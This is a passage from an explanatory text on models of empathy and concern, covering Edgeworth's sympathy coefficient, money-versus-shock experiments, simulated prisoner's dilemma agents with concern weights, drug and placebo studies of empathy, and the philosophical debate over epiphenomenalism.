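Byrnes's objection seems right about resemblance alone, but the dedicated mechanism could be quite simple. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, so perhaps signs of distress are unpleasant from birth. Suppose the sight of Ben's distress gives Ana an innate feeling of −3. The learning rule would then stop changing her prediction once it reached −3, with "rejection" at −10 and "someone else's" at +7. She would continue to feel three tenths as bad as she would about her own rejection, as if s were 0.3.

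## Models of concern for another person's welfare

The agent in the rescue task learned to free its companion because this ended the pain it shared. Economists have usually represented helping more directly, by counting the other person's gains among the things the helper wants. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth considered two people, X and Y, negotiating a contract that gives X a utility of P and Y a utility of Π. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone.) A selfish X would try to make P as large as possible. Edgeworth suggested that in calm moments X might instead maximise

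P + λΠ,

where λ is X's "coefficient of effective sympathy". Y has a coefficient too. If both coefficients are 0, each bargains only for himself. As they rise, the range of contracts on which the two might settle gets narrower. If both reach 1, X and Y want to maximise the same sum and have nothing left to disagree about.

### The concern weight

In a more recent version, λ runs from 0 to 1, and a person's own outcomes get the remaining weight, 1 − λ. This is the concern weight. (The λ in inverse planning was a different quantity.)

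Suppose Ana could spend the evening with Ben, which would cost her 1 and gain him 4. She goes if

−(1 − λ) + 4λ > 0,

which simplifies to 5λ > 1, so she goes if λ exceeds 0.2. With Edgeworth's formula the condition is −1 + 4λ > 0, and his coefficient has to exceed 0.25. The two conditions describe the same Ana, because his coefficient equals λ/(1 − λ), and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Both assume that we can compare a unit of Ben's welfare with a unit of hers.

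Ana also needs cognitive empathy to work out that her visit would gain Ben 4. If she wrongly thinks it would gain him only 2, she goes only if λ exceeds a third. With a λ of 0.3 she would stay at home, and an observer might conclude that she cares too little about Ben, when she has actually misjudged how much he wants company. To estimate a concern weight from choices, a researcher therefore has to know what people believe is at stake.

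### Money against electric shocks

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) dealt with this by stating the stakes exactly. The researchers assigned 80 pairs of strangers to the roles of decider and receiver. Each decider sat alone and made at least 150 choices, such as between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. The decider always got the money, but in half the choices the shocks were for the receiver. The researchers adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold, kept the choices secret, and carried out one choice at the end.

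Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, write the model that best described these choices as

value of the more painful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

The higher this value, the more likely the decider is to choose that option. The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to harm, and each decider has one κ for their own pain and another for the receiver's. A decider is indifferent when the extra money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, a price of 20p per shock corresponds to a κ of about 0.17, and a price of 40p to about 0.29.

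Those were the average prices reported in the University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*. Deciders gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p to spare the receiver. To accept additional shocks, they wanted 30p for each of their own and 50p for each of the receiver's. Most deciders wanted more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, but at these prices the typical decider would still take the £15 in the example, which pays about £1.67 for each extra shock to the stranger.

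Taken literally, 40p against 20p means that a stranger's pain counts twice as much as one's own, a concern weight of two thirds. But the same people gave only 20% of their winnings to charity. If other people's welfare in general had counted twice as much as their own, they would presumably have given away most of the money, so a single weight doesn't fit both results.

One explanation is that κ measures more than concern. Suppose a decider asks for 20p to take a shock himself and dislikes a stranger's shock just as much, but feels that money earned by shocking a stranger is worth only half its face value. He will ask for 40p to shock the stranger. Yu and colleagues describe a later brain-imaging study that supports this explanation. The insula and the anterior cingulate cortex responded when deciders expected someone to be in pain, but the strength of the response to the stranger's pain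 did not predict how much more they charged for it than for their own. The dorsal striatum, a region that responds to profit, responded less to money earned from the stranger's shocks, and this weaker response did predict the difference. Because this evidence concerns only the difference between the two prices, shared feeling may still explain why people charge anything at all for a stranger's pain.

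Other experiments show that the result depends on the type of choice. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated the result but found that people were less willing to accept pain for someone else's benefit than for their own. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people choose between options that would either earn or lose them money. When they stood to gain, κ was higher for the other person than for themselves, as before. When they could reduce their own losses by accepting more shocks for the other person, the difference disappeared. People apparently feel more entitled to hurt a stranger to avoid losing money than to earn it.

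### Concern in the prisoner's dilemma

In these experiments, the receiver had no choices to make. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studied concern between two simulated agents that affect each other. The agents play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.

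| Agent's action | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Agent gets 3, partner gets 3 | Agent gets 0, partner gets 5 |
| Defect | Agent gets 5, partner gets 0 | Agent gets 1, partner gets 1 |

Whatever the partner does, the agent gets more by defecting. Yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Let p be the partner's chance of cooperating. The agent can expect 3p if it cooperates and 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p if it defects, so cooperating costs it 1 + p. The partner can expect 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p if the agent cooperates and 1 − p if it defects, so it gains 4 − p from the agent's cooperation. With the concern weight, the advantage of cooperating is

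−(1 − λ)(1 + p) + λ(4 − p) = 5λ − p − 1.

If the partner is certain to defect, p is 0 and the agent faces the same choice as Ana, whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 4. It should cooperate if λ exceeds 0.2. If the partner is certain to cooperate, the agent must give up 2 for the partner to gain 3, so it should cooperate only if λ exceeds 0.4. An agent with a λ of 0.3 should therefore cooperate when its partner is certain to defect, but defect when its partner is certain to cooperate. Most people would do the opposite, because they care about fairness or about what happens next, and the formula includes neither.

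Each round, the agent predicts p from the history of the game, computes the advantage, and cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4 × advantage)). With a weight of 0.5 and a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, the advantage is 2.5 − 0.9 − 1 = 0.6 and the agent cooperates about 92% of the time. Two agents that independently cooperated at this rate would both cooperate in about 84% of rounds.

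The model comes from active inference, but in this game an action's expected free energy is just its expected payoff with the sign reversed. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of model should give the same main result if they also separate predicting what a partner will do from valuing the partner's outcomes.

In one version, the agents also learn about each other. Each keeps many hypotheses about how inclined its partner is to cooperate, how strongly it returns cooperation, how consistent it is and how large its concern weight is. After every move, the agent updates how likely it considers each hypothesis. It also slightly favours actions that should reveal its partner's concern weight. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when their concern weights were equal.

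| Concern weight of both agents | Mutual cooperation with learning | Mutual cooperation without learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 99% | almost 100% |

With learning, mutual cooperation therefore passes half at a weight of about 0.4 and 80% by 0.5.

The threshold is less clear when the weights differ. For an agent with a weight of 0.2 and a partner with 0.7, two analyses without learning give mutual cooperation in 49% and 1.8% of rounds. The formula yields about 50% if the agent expects its partner to defect and 1.8% if it expects cooperation, so the agents may have made different predictions in the two analyses.

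### Prediction without concern, and concern without protection

Albarracin and colleagues also compared agents that were equally able to learn about their partners but gave different weights to their partners' outcomes. Two agents with a weight of 0 almost never cooperated with each other, while two with a weight of 0.6 cooperated in 95% of rounds. They conclude that predicting a partner does not produce cooperation unless the agent also gives weight to the partner's outcomes.

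This follows from the formula, so the simulation illustrates the point more than it tests it. With λ at 0, the advantage of cooperating is −(1 + p), which is negative whatever the agent predicts. The conclusion also depends on the agents considering only the current round. In another experiment, agents with a weight of 0.3 played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's previous move. They cooperated in 47% of rounds when they considered one round at a time and in 95% when they planned two rounds ahead, because cooperating now would bring cooperation later. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest might produce some of the same behavior as concern, so an observer can't infer a high concern weight from cooperation alone.

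Defection is no easier to interpret. When the researchers gave agents a negative weight on their partner's outcomes, to represent spite, the agents behaved almost exactly like selfish ones. Both defected nearly all the time, so someone watching the game could not have told spite from indifference.

Concern also left agents open to exploitation. An agent with a weight of 0.6 kept cooperating with a partner whose weight was 0, and the partner kept defecting, so the first got almost nothing per round and the second almost 5. In a further test, an agent with the same weight of 0.6 faced a partner that always defected, and it cooperated even though it predicted the defections almost perfectly.

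This again follows from the formula. With a weight of 0.6 on its partner's payoff, the agent values this outcome at 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, so by its own standard it has lost nothing. We call it exploitation because we think an agent's own payoff should have a weight greater than 0.4, or because we object to a partner that takes everything and gives nothing back. A model would need a term for fairness or reciprocity to represent the second reason.

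### Caring behaviour without a feeling

Albarracin and colleagues state that their model leaves out affective sharing and emotional contagion. Nothing in 5λ − p − 1 represents the agent's feelings. The payoff of 5 could be read as pleasure, but only the partner's. The model therefore shows that an algorithm can produce caring behaviour, in the sense of giving something up to benefit another, without representing any feeling in the helper.

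Choices that fit this model do not show that human concern works this way, because shared feelings can produce the same choices. If Ana is entirely selfish but shares a fraction s of Ben's feelings, visiting him costs her 1 and his improvement of 4 gives her 4s, so she goes if −1 + 4s > 0. This is Edgeworth's condition with s in place of λ. An Ana who shares a quarter of Ben's feelings will make the same choice, at any cost and any gain, as an Ana who feels nothing but gives his welfare a weight of 0.25, so a researcher who fits a weight to their visits cannot tell them apart.

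The two Anas would behave differently if they could avoid finding out how Ben was. The selfish Ana might well choose not to know, since his misery can't lower her mood if she never hears of it. The other Ana would gain nothing from ignorance, because she wants him to be better off whether or not she hears about it. An experiment to find out which description fits people would have to vary what they feel or can escape, as well as what they can give.

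Albarracin and colleagues also set the weight λ from outside the model, so it can represent the effects of concern but not its origin. They mention the view that stable care depends on having bodily needs of one's own, and they suggest giving agents something like a need for affiliation that only a partner's welfare can satisfy. That would bring the model closer to the agent in the rescue task. Nobody has yet shown that such a need is the only practical way to produce reliable concern, but if it is, feeling might play a part in producing the weight, even though the formula has no term for it.

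### Concern that changes

The λ in these simulations is the same in every round, but people's concern for others varies, as Edgeworth expected. He thought sympathy was at work within families in his own day and might one day extend to politics, and he associated it with calm moments rather than moments of "rushing to self-gratification".

The simplest way to include closeness is to give Ana a different weight for each person. If her weight is 0.3 for Ben and 0.05 for a stranger, she will give up 1 unit to help Ben when he gains more than about 2.3 units, but the stranger would have to gain more than 19. This doesn't explain why the weights are 0.3 and 0.05. Part of the answer may be that unexpected help raises the weight, as it raised the response to pain in Hein's experiment.

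Yu and colleagues point out that people feel guilty or fear blame when they cause harm. This might explain why deciders charged so much for a stranger's shocks and gave so little to charity, since nobody would blame them for the suffering that a charity relieves. Ana's concern may also depend on whether she blames Ben. If he lost the job because he had lied about his qualifications, she might be less willing to give up her evening, even though he would enjoy her company just as much. A model could represent this by combining the concern weight with the appraisal of who is responsible.

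Fatigue is harder to represent, because it can affect several parts of the formula. If Ana is exhausted, the visit may lower her own welfare by 3, and with a weight of 0.3 on the other person's welfare she stays at home because −0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.9, even though she cares as much as ever. Alternatively, that weight may have dropped to 0.1, in which case she would stay at home even if the visit still lowered her welfare by only 1. One could distinguish these cases by seeing how much money she would give up to help in a way that takes no effort. Exhaustion might also make her care less about everything, herself included. Albarracin and colleagues show that if the weights on both people's outcomes shrink by the same factor, λ stays the same and the agent only becomes less consistent in its choices.

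Drugs may affect the weight. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that citalopram, an antidepressant, raised κ both for people's own pain and for the receiver's, without changing the difference between the two.

To protect agents from exploitation, Albarracin and colleagues propose letting λ depend on how much the partner seems to care, and they say they are also working on a version in which it depends on the agent's own resources. To illustrate the first idea, suppose an agent starts with a weight of 0.6 and after each round moves it 30% of the way towards the weight it infers in its partner. Against a partner with a weight of 0, the agent's weight falls to 0.42, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.14. After four rounds it is below 0.2, and cooperating with a partner that always defects is no longer worthwhile.

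This rule prevents exploitation but goes too far, because it also removes concern that doesn't depend on getting anything back, which people rightly value. A newborn gives no weight to its parents' welfare, so parents who followed the rule would lose interest in their child within days. A nurse would likewise lose interest in an unconscious patient. Ana can refuse to lend Ben more money after he has failed to repay her twice, and still hope that he finds a job. To represent that, a model would have to separate her concern for Ben from her willingness to let him exploit it.

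## Experiments on whether empathy needs affect

We cannot tell from Ana's choices alone whether she visits Ben because she shares his feelings or because his welfare matters to her. Experimenters can try to find out by changing the feeling. If they dull a person's own pain and that person's empathy also weakens, the empathy presumably depended partly on that feeling.

Some parts of empathy may need affect and others may not, so an experiment has to measure them separately. Researchers usually measure understanding by asking participants how much pain another person is in, and sharing by asking how unpleasant the pain was to witness. They measure concern by ratings of sympathy or, better, by offers of help.

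Suppose an electric shock feels like a 6 to Ana, and a painkiller reduces this to 4. If she judges Ben's pain by imagining the shock on her own hand, her estimate of his pain also falls to 4, and with s at 0.3 the feeling she shares falls from 1.8 to 1.2. If she judges his pain from the situation, as an appraisal program would, her estimate stays at 6. The drug could still lower s to 0.2, which would also reduce her shared feeling to 1.2, so only her estimate of Ben's pain distinguishes the two cases.

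### Relieving pain with a dummy pill

An inactive pill can relieve pain if the person who takes it believes it works, an effect called placebo analgesia. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) used this effect to lower people's pain. They randomly assigned 120 students in Vienna to a placebo group or a control group, and analysed the results of 102. A doctor told the placebo group that the pill was an approved, expensive and highly effective painkiller. To strengthen this belief, the researchers gave the group four moderate shocks and pretended that these were as strong as shocks the participants had earlier rated extremely painful.

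In the scanner, an arrow showed whether the next shock was for the participant or a second person, and whether it would hurt. The second person worked for the researchers and had quietly left the room. Participants saw photographs of her face and knew she had not taken the pill.

The placebo group rated both their own shocks and the other woman's as less painful than the control group did, and found hers less unpleasant to witness. They also showed less activity in the left anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex for both.

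Placebo pain relief depends partly on opioids that the body makes. In a second experiment, 50 people went through the placebo procedure, and half also received naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. All three ratings were higher with naltrexone than without it, and about the same as in the control group of the first experiment.

This is stronger evidence than a scan showing that the same region responds to both kinds of pain, because the researchers changed participants' own pain and their response to other people's pain changed with it. The most likely explanation is that people use their own capacity for pain to register someone else's. But participants could also have used their own pain as evidence. Someone who has just felt a mild shock has some reason to think that the shocks are mild, even if she should attribute the mildness to the pill. She could then judge that another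 person's shock hurts less without feeling anything on that person's behalf.

Rütgen and colleagues point out that naltrexone may have affected empathy only indirectly, by bringing back the participants' own pain. They had also excluded ten people from the placebo group because the pill did not work on them. Nobody in the control group could be excluded for this reason, so the remaining placebo group may have been more suggestible than the controls.

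Whatever the mechanism, the pill made people's understanding of the other woman's pain worse, since nothing had relieved her pain. They erred like someone who imagines herself in another person's situation and forgets that the other person is different from her. An accurate model of how people judge pain would have to make the same mistake.

The effect extends beyond pain but does not appear in every version of the experiment. In *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021) found that the placebo painkiller also affected people's own experience of unpleasant touch. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) found that pain relief from a placebo gel on one hand did not reduce empathy for people pictured in pain.

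### Blocking opioids without telling anyone

To reduce the influence of belief, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another. Both times, they told participants that the pill would improve the scanner images. The researchers expected naltrexone to make shocks hurt more, because it blocks the body's own painkillers, and therefore to strengthen empathy.

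Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to witness another person's shocks. The drug did not reliably change their ratings of the other person's pain or how long they could keep a hand in cold water.

The result supports the theory in one respect, because people's own pain and the unpleasantness they shared again changed in the same direction. But nobody knows why naltrexone would relieve pain here. In earlier research, it sometimes increased pain, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference, unless something had already activated the opioid system. With 35 participants and effects this small, chance is also a plausible explanation.

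Braunstein and colleagues conclude that the drug acts mainly on the affective side of empathy. Their own data support this only weakly. Ratings of the other person's pain also fell, by more than half as much as ratings of unpleasantness. Only the fall in unpleasantness was reliable, but that does not show that the two falls differed. Stronger support comes from the studies they review of psilocybin, LSD, MDMA and alcohol, in which participants did not know what they had taken. All but one of these studies found effects only on the affective side, and the exception, a study of LSD, found effects on both sides.

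However, naltrexone can affect understanding. Zhao (2020), in *Pharmacological fMRI provides evidence for opioidergic modulation*, reports that the drug made people less sensitive to facial expressions of pain when they had to distinguish them from disgust. Zhao links the related activity, in a brain region that processes faces, to visual perception rather than affect, so a drug's effect on empathy does not necessarily come from a change in feeling.

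### Paracetamol and other people's pain and pleasure

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a real painkiller that researchers can give without revealing who has received it. Ohio State University's *When you take acetaminophen, you don't feel others' pain as much* describes research by Dominik Mischkowski, Baldwin Way and Jennifer Crocker. They gave students a drink with either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or no drug, waited an hour, and asked them to read about people who had, for example, caught their fingers in a door or lost their father.

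In the first experiment, with 80 students, those on paracetamol felt less distress at the stories and judged the people with physical injuries to be in less pain. In the second, with 114 students, those on paracetamol again felt less distress, and also less sympathy, but judged the people's pain to be about the same as the other students did.

The second group also listened to blasts of noise and then imagined another student hearing them. Students who had taken paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant and responded less to the other student's discomfort. Their own lower discomfort statistically accounted for this weaker response, but not for their weaker responses to the stories or to a ball game in which two players stopped throwing the ball to a third. Either the drug weakens empathy in more than one way, or its effect on noise doesn't reliably indicate how much it dulls other feelings.

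The same 114 students also read happy stories, such as one about a man whose girlfriend accepts his proposal. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) found in *A Social Analgesic?* that paracetamol reduced the pleasure and warmth the students felt. It did not reliably change how positive they considered the event or how much pleasure they thought the person in the story felt. It did not affect their general mood either. This suggests that the drug weakens feelings on other people's behalf in general, including pleasant ones. But the finding does not independently confirm the earlier result, because the participants were the same. About 62% of them guessed correctly what they had drunk, although adjusting for their guesses made little difference to the results.

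In a separate experiment, *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025) showed 127 people pictures of hands and feet in painful and painless situations. They found no reliable difference between paracetamol and sugar in either cognitive or emotional empathy. If the Ohio effects are real, an experiment of this size would detect the effect on distress about three times in four, but the effect on judgements of pain only about one time in four. The result is therefore some evidence against the effect on distress, but very little evidence about the effect on judgements of pain. Men, but not women, saw less pain in the pictures if they had taken paracetamol. The researchers looked for this difference only after the main comparison had shown no reliable effect, so it needs a separate test.

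It is also unclear how much paracetamol dulls social feelings. In *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses*, unexpected rejection slowed people's hearts whether or not they had taken the drug. The groups differed only in their behaviour, as people without paracetamol gradually learned to expect fewer acceptances, while those who had taken it remained as optimistic as before. The researchers suggest that rejection may have hurt the paracetamol group less, but a modeller could equally describe the difference as a lower learning rate for bad news.

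The Ohio experiments measured concern by asking students to rate their feelings of sympathy. A drug that dulls feelings will lower these ratings even if the students are just as willing to help.

### Whether pain relief reduces helping

In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) measured helping directly. They gave 45 people a placebo painkiller and compared them with 45 who received nothing. Each participant then chose 75 times between resting, in which case another person would supposedly receive six painful shocks, and squeezing a handle to spare that person one to five of them. Each squeeze required 30% to 70% of the participant's maximum strength.

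The pill relieved the participants' own pain, but this time it had no reliable effect on how they rated the other person's pain or on how unpleasant they found it to witness. It reduced helping only when the effort would spare the other person a single shock. Those on the pill who chose to help also squeezed slightly less hard. The two groups squeezed about equally hard in a single attempt at the end to win money for themselves, so the pill doesn't seem to have made people generally lazy, although one attempt is a weak check.

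Lowering the concern weight, λ, would produce roughly this pattern, with an effect only at the smallest benefit. Suppose that squeezing is worth −1 to a participant and each shock prevented is worth 2 to the other person. She helps if −(1 − λ) + 2nλ is positive, where n is the number of shocks she can prevent. This requires λ to exceed 1/3 when she can prevent one shock, but only 1/11 when she can prevent five. If the pill lowers her λ from 0.35 to 0.30, she stops helping when she can prevent one shock but still helps when she can prevent five.

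Participants who found the other person's pain more unpleasant also helped more often (a correlation of 0.22). Their estimates of how much pain the other person was in did not predict helping. This fits the idea that feeling, rather than understanding alone, moves people to help, but a correlation does not establish that the feeling caused the helping.

Hartmann and colleagues' calculation that shared unpleasantness explained the pill's effect on helping deserves little weight. They measured each person's response to the placebo as 7 minus her rating of her own pain, so a participant who habitually gave low ratings would look like a strong responder who shared little of other people's pain.

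### People who lack a feeling

Pills dull feelings a little for an hour or two. Studying people who have lacked a feeling for years is a more extreme test, though their condition may have changed much else in their lives.

The neurologist Nicolas Danziger studied people born unable to feel pain. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone, but tended to underestimate it when they had to judge from the injury alone. So someone can understand pain without having felt it, at least when the other person shows it. Their understanding may still have depended on affect, because they could draw on the fear and grief they had felt. They had also spent their lives learning what makes other people wince.

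Results for touch are less encouraging. Rütgen and colleagues cite research on patients who could not feel a certain kind of pleasant touch and could not accurately judge how it felt to others. This may be because mild pleasure shows less clearly in the face than pain does.

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying their own feelings. Geoffrey Bird and Tania Singer found that the more severe a participant's alexithymia was, the less their insula responded to another person's pain, whether or not the participant was autistic. The finding concerns sharing another person's feelings, but how to interpret it depends on what the insula response measures, because someone who cannot name a feeling may still have it.

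People with psychopathy show little concern for others, and Lockwood notes that they may also respond atypically to other people's experiences. In an experiment by Harma Meffert and colleagues, offenders with psychopathy showed weaker brain responses than other people when they watched someone being hurt or comforted, but their responses were closer to normal when they were told to empathise. If these responses reflect sharing, the offenders were able to share but did not do so by default. The fraction s would then depend partly on what a person is trying to do. Alternatively, the instruction may have made them pay more attention to the screen. In either case, the result does not show that they cared more about the person they were watching.

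Simone Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found that damage to one frontal region of the brain mainly impaired emotional empathy, while damage to another mainly impaired cognitive empathy. This is good evidence that sharing other people's feelings and understanding them can be impaired separately, though injuries are seldom confined to one region and the tests for the two abilities were quite different. Rütgen and colleagues also mention patients with damage to the anterior insula, who showed less empathy for pain.

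### Whether felt and observed pain share a brain pattern

Many of these conclusions rely on the anterior insula and the cingulate cortex responding both to one's own pain and to other people's. As Rütgen and colleagues explain, the smallest unit a scanner can distinguish contains thousands of neurons, so one's own pain and another person's may activate different neurons. Both regions also respond to mental effort and to almost anything that stands out.

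According to Lockwood, the main pathway that carries pain signals from the body reaches the back of the insula but apparently not the front. Electrical stimulation of the back of the insula produces feelings of pain and warmth, while stimulation of other parts does not. Activity in the front of the insula when Ana sees Ben hurt himself is therefore also poor evidence that she feels anything like his sting, though it might still reflect how bad the sting is.

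Researchers can get more information from the same scans by looking for a pattern of activity across many small areas at once. Anjali Krishnan and colleagues used this method in 2016 and found that the pattern that tracked people's own pain did not track pain they observed, or vice versa. This counts against the claim that the brain represents the two in the same way. But the participants felt heat on their skin and observed injuries in pictures, so some of the difference may come from the type of stimulus. Rütgen and colleagues describe a similar finding about social rejection, which earlier researchers had likened to physical pain because it activated some of the same regions.

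The pattern studies and the placebo experiments are compatible. Rütgen and colleagues claim only that the two kinds of pain partly rely on the same processes, mainly those that make pain unpleasant, and this overlap could be too small to dominate a pattern. If changing one kind of pain also changes the other, the two are connected, but they need not be identical.

### Concern without distress, and affect that people don't notice

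The best-known evidence that people can care without sharing distress comes from training studies by Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer. Volunteers who practised sharing other people's suffering felt worse when they watched videos of people in distress. After they then practised compassion, which involves deliberately wishing others well, they felt better while watching similar videos. They knew which attitude they were being taught, so some may have reported what the researchers hoped to hear.

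If the reports are honest, concern does not require a feeling that matches the other person's. It may still require some feeling, because compassion in these studies was itself a warm and pleasant state. A model that left out shared distress would be consistent with the results, but they don't support leaving out all affect.

Ratings may also miss some affect. Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice the expressions. Thirsty participants poured and drank more of a fruit drink after the happy faces, although they reported no change in how they felt. If unreported affect can influence drinking, it might influence helping too, so a report of no unpleasantness doesn't show that a participant helped without affect. The thirsty participants may, however, have had a brief feeling and forgotten it before anyone asked. Whether a reaction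 that nobody feels should count as affect is also partly a philosophical question.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that past outcomes leave somatic markers, bodily signals that, even when unnoticed, make an option seem good or bad before a person has reasoned about it. The main evidence comes from a gambling task with four decks of cards, two of which offer larger wins but lose money in the long run. Before taking a card from a losing deck, healthy players began to sweat slightly, and they learned to avoid those decks. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes did neither.

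Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well usually knew which decks were better. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their choices, and the sweating might result from that knowledge. The task also involves only the player's own money, so it applies to empathy at most by analogy. It suggests that someone might know that a visit would help Ben and still not be moved to go.

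### Effects on understanding, sharing and concern

The table compares the drug and placebo experiments. The figures are reductions, expressed in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Treatment | Own discomfort | Understanding | Sharing | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo painkiller, 102 people | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.44 | Not measured |
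| Naltrexone alone, 35 people | 0.43 | 0.21, not reliable | 0.36 | Not measured |
| Paracetamol, both Ohio experiments | 0.47, noise only | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.45, by questionnaire |
| Placebo painkiller, 90 people | Reduced | No reliable change | No reliable change | Less help, only for the smallest benefit |

The naltrexone figures compare people with themselves, so their size is not strictly comparable with the rest. "Sharing" is a loose label for the paracetamol result, because the students rated their own distress, and people can be distressed by a story without feeling what the character feels.

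Understanding fell clearly only when people believed they had taken a painkiller. Without that belief, the effect on understanding was about half the size of the effect on sharing. Danziger's patients could also recognize pain in a face without having felt pain themselves. Affect therefore seems to contribute to understanding, particularly when people have little other information, but people can largely understand a feeling without sharing it. This is encouraging for models that infer emotions from goals and beliefs, although a model without feelings would not reproduce the errors people make when they use their own feelings to judge someone else's.

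The effect on sharing is less informative than it looks, because sharing is by definition a feeling, and a drug that dulls feelings should dull this one too. The more interesting result is that a person's own pain and the unpleasantness of someone else's pain usually changed together. This suggests that s depends on the state of the person who shares, and that a model of sharing should include that state. But Braunstein and colleagues acknowledge that the placebo findings all come from their own laboratory and have not been independently replicated, and the 90-person experiment from that laboratory did not reproduce the effect on empathy.

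The evidence is thinnest for concern. Studies of compassion training suggest that people can be concerned for someone without sharing their distress, and the only experiment that measured helping found that people helped slightly less after pain relief. None of these experiments removed all affect and then tested whether people still helped, so it remains untested whether Ana could visit Ben out of concern without feeling anything.

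## Whether felt quality has effects, and whether a formula could describe it

Suppose a drug removed all of Ana's feelings for an evening, and she stayed at home instead of going to help Ben. Something the drug changed must normally move her to help him. But the drug would have changed both her neural activity and her feelings, and nobody knows how to change only one of these. The experiment could not show whether the feeling itself normally moves her or only the neural activity behind it.

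Philosophers discuss this problem by asking whether feelings are epiphenomena. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors in the late nineteenth century used "epiphenomenon" for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it. Applied to feelings, the word can express either of two claims:

- Affective processes do no work. The changes in Ben's brain and body when he is disappointed have no influence on what he does next.
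- Felt quality does no work. Those changes influence what he does, but what the disappointment is like for him does not.

Experiments can test whether affective processes have effects, and the placebo studies of pain and helping suggest that they do. But such experiments cannot settle whether felt quality has effects, because epiphenomenalists usually accept that the brain processes have effects and deny only that their felt quality does.

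### The case for epiphenomenalism

The biologist Thomas Huxley gave the view its best-known image in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), where he compared consciousness to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which has no influence on the engine's machinery. He applied this to people as well as animals. On this view, when Ben decides to throw the letter away, a brain state moves his arm, and his feeling of deciding is only a "symbol" of that state.

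Part of Huxley's evidence was a French soldier with a head wound who regularly went into trances. During them he would dress, smoke and aim his cane like a rifle, but he did not react to pins or electric shocks. Huxley concluded that purposeful behaviour doesn't need consciousness. This may be true of some behaviour, though nobody could be sure that the soldier felt nothing. Huxley also mentioned that the man was normally honest but stole whatever he could during his trances. His brain was also working differently then, so the stealing doesn't show that consciousness affects behaviour.

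A more general argument doesn't depend on unusual patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* traces the view mainly to the premise that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, known as the causal closure of the physical. Ben's arm moves because his muscles contract, and they contract because nerves fire. If each step is enough to produce the next, there is nothing left for a feeling to cause, assuming the feeling is something more than the firing of nerves. Even if the feeling and the nerves both caused the movement, the arm would have moved without the feeling, so the feeling wouldn't be needed to explain it.

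This argument applies only if felt quality is something more than the physical events. Frank Jackson gave the most famous reason for thinking so in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) ("qualia" is the philosophers' word for felt qualities). He imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, her complete physical knowledge did not include every fact.

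The same story works for affect. Imagine a neuroscientist who, like Danziger's patients, was born unable to feel pain. She has learned every physical fact about pain, including an equation that perfectly predicts how people rate it. If a doctor cured her and she then burned her hand, she would presumably learn what pain is like, which she had not learned from the equation.

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary learns no new fact but gains the ability to recognise red by sight and to imagine it later. Someone who has read everything about swimming also gains something when she first floats, but we don't conclude that the physics of water was incomplete. This is a good answer to the claim that physics leaves out a fact. Even on their view, though, studying a formula doesn't give anyone the ability to imagine the feeling it describes.

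### Why harmful things hurt

The psychologist William James attacked Huxley's view in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). One of his arguments starts from the observation that harmful things usually feel bad and useful things usually feel good. Burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. James thought the exceptions, such as drunkenness, concerned experiences that were not vital or not universal.

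If feelings influence behaviour, natural selection explains why they match what helps or harms an animal. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would seek it out and die. But if feelings have no effect on behaviour, an animal could enjoy being burned and still pull its paw out of the fire, because its nerves would move the paw anyway. Such animals would survive as well as any others, so selection could not have removed them, and it would be pure luck that burns hurt.

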